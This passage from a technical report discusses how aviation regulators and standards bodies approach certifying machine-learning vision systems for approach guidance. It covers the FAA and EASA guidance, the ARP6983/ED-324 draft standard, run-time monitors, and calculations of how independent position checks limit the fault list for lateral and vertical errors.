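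The FAA roadmap makes in-service monitoring part of an aircraft's continued operational safety programme, which also deals with changes in operating conditions. A developer may use recorded data to retrain a network, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. Faster assurance would therefore let developers correct faults found in service sooner.

### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

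EASA's guidance is a concept paper on AI that includes an operational domain, an operational design domain for the AI component, and learning assurance, a structured process for the data, training and testing. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Issue 02 of the paper appeared in March 2024, and the agency plans Issue 03 as part of a phase that runs until 2027. Durand and colleagues write that EASA considers an estimated failure probability necessary but not sufficient for certification.

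Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, and opened it to three months of public comment, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The agency planned a second proposal for 2026.

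In its roadmap, first issued in July 2024, the FAA expects existing aircraft safety rules to be adequate for networks that do not change in service. The developer must consider the full range of operating conditions over the product's life. The agency agrees on detailed criteria with each applicant and encourages companies to start with less critical functions. It planned to publish papers on specific uses in early 2026 but gave no date for general guidance. It thought methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years.

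The main industry standard is a joint project of SAE International and EUROCAE, which call it ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Supporting information and example uses are due in mid-2027.

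These documents apply to AI in aviation generally. ICAO's guidance for GBAS is more specific and includes a regional limit on the ionospheric gradient. A company seeking approval for a vision system would have to propose its own limits for haze, markings and neighbouring runways, and persuade the authority that those limits are adequate.

### Whether other defences can replace a complete list

A strong reason to demand a complete list of faults is that an unlisted fault adds nothing to the calculated integrity risk, however often it occurs. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to opaque systems more broadly. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes it as calling "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they make decisions.

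Durand and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately treat the network as a black box. They measure how often it fails across its operational domain and rely on other systems to check its output. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another report for the FAA, also considers run-time assurance, in which a monitor can restrict an AI system or switch to a backup. It concludes that certifying such systems still requires significant advances.

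Limits on the operating domain can shorten the list of faults by excluding night, snow or closely spaced runways, but only if the crew or the aircraft can recognise those conditions. Monitors that inspect the image cannot replace the rest of the list, because engineers know how often the monitors catch the faults they have tested, but not other faults.

An independent position can reveal an error whatever its cause. By the calculation for parallel runways, such a check misses at most one error in 1,000 if the error is at least 7.5 times the standard deviation σ of the independent position. With a horizontal alert limit of 40 m, the fault list has to cover only the dangerous errors that are too small for the check:

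| Independent sideways position | σ | Errors the check catches | Errors left for the fault list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate satellite position | 5 m | Above 38 m | None |
| Satellite position that just meets Category I accuracy | 8 m | Above 60 m | 40 to 60 m |
| Inertial unit after one minute without satellites | 30 m | Above 225 m | 40 to 225 m |
| Inertial unit after 150 seconds | 77 m | Above 580 m | 40 to 580 m |

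The check still requires a limit on the total rate of faults from all causes. A check that misses one fault in 1,000 is good enough only if that total is no higher than the 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per approach that Thys and colleagues assume. Flying the 19,000 fault-free approaches needed to support that figure is far more practical than measuring a separate rate for every cause.

This method is harder to apply to height. Detecting a 10 m error would require an independent height with a σ of about 1.3 m, but even the strictest Category I accuracy requirement, 4 m (95%), corresponds to a σ of about 2 m. In its roadmap, the FAA asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not the primary system. The question applies here because a source that could detect a 10 m height error would be accurate enough to guide the approach itself, unlike an inertial position, which can rule out a parallel runway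 without being accurate enough to guide a landing.

Independent sensors can therefore detect large errors that are missing from the fault list, but the list must still include all the small ones. During a satellite outage, the inertial position becomes less accurate every second, so the list must cover larger and larger errors.
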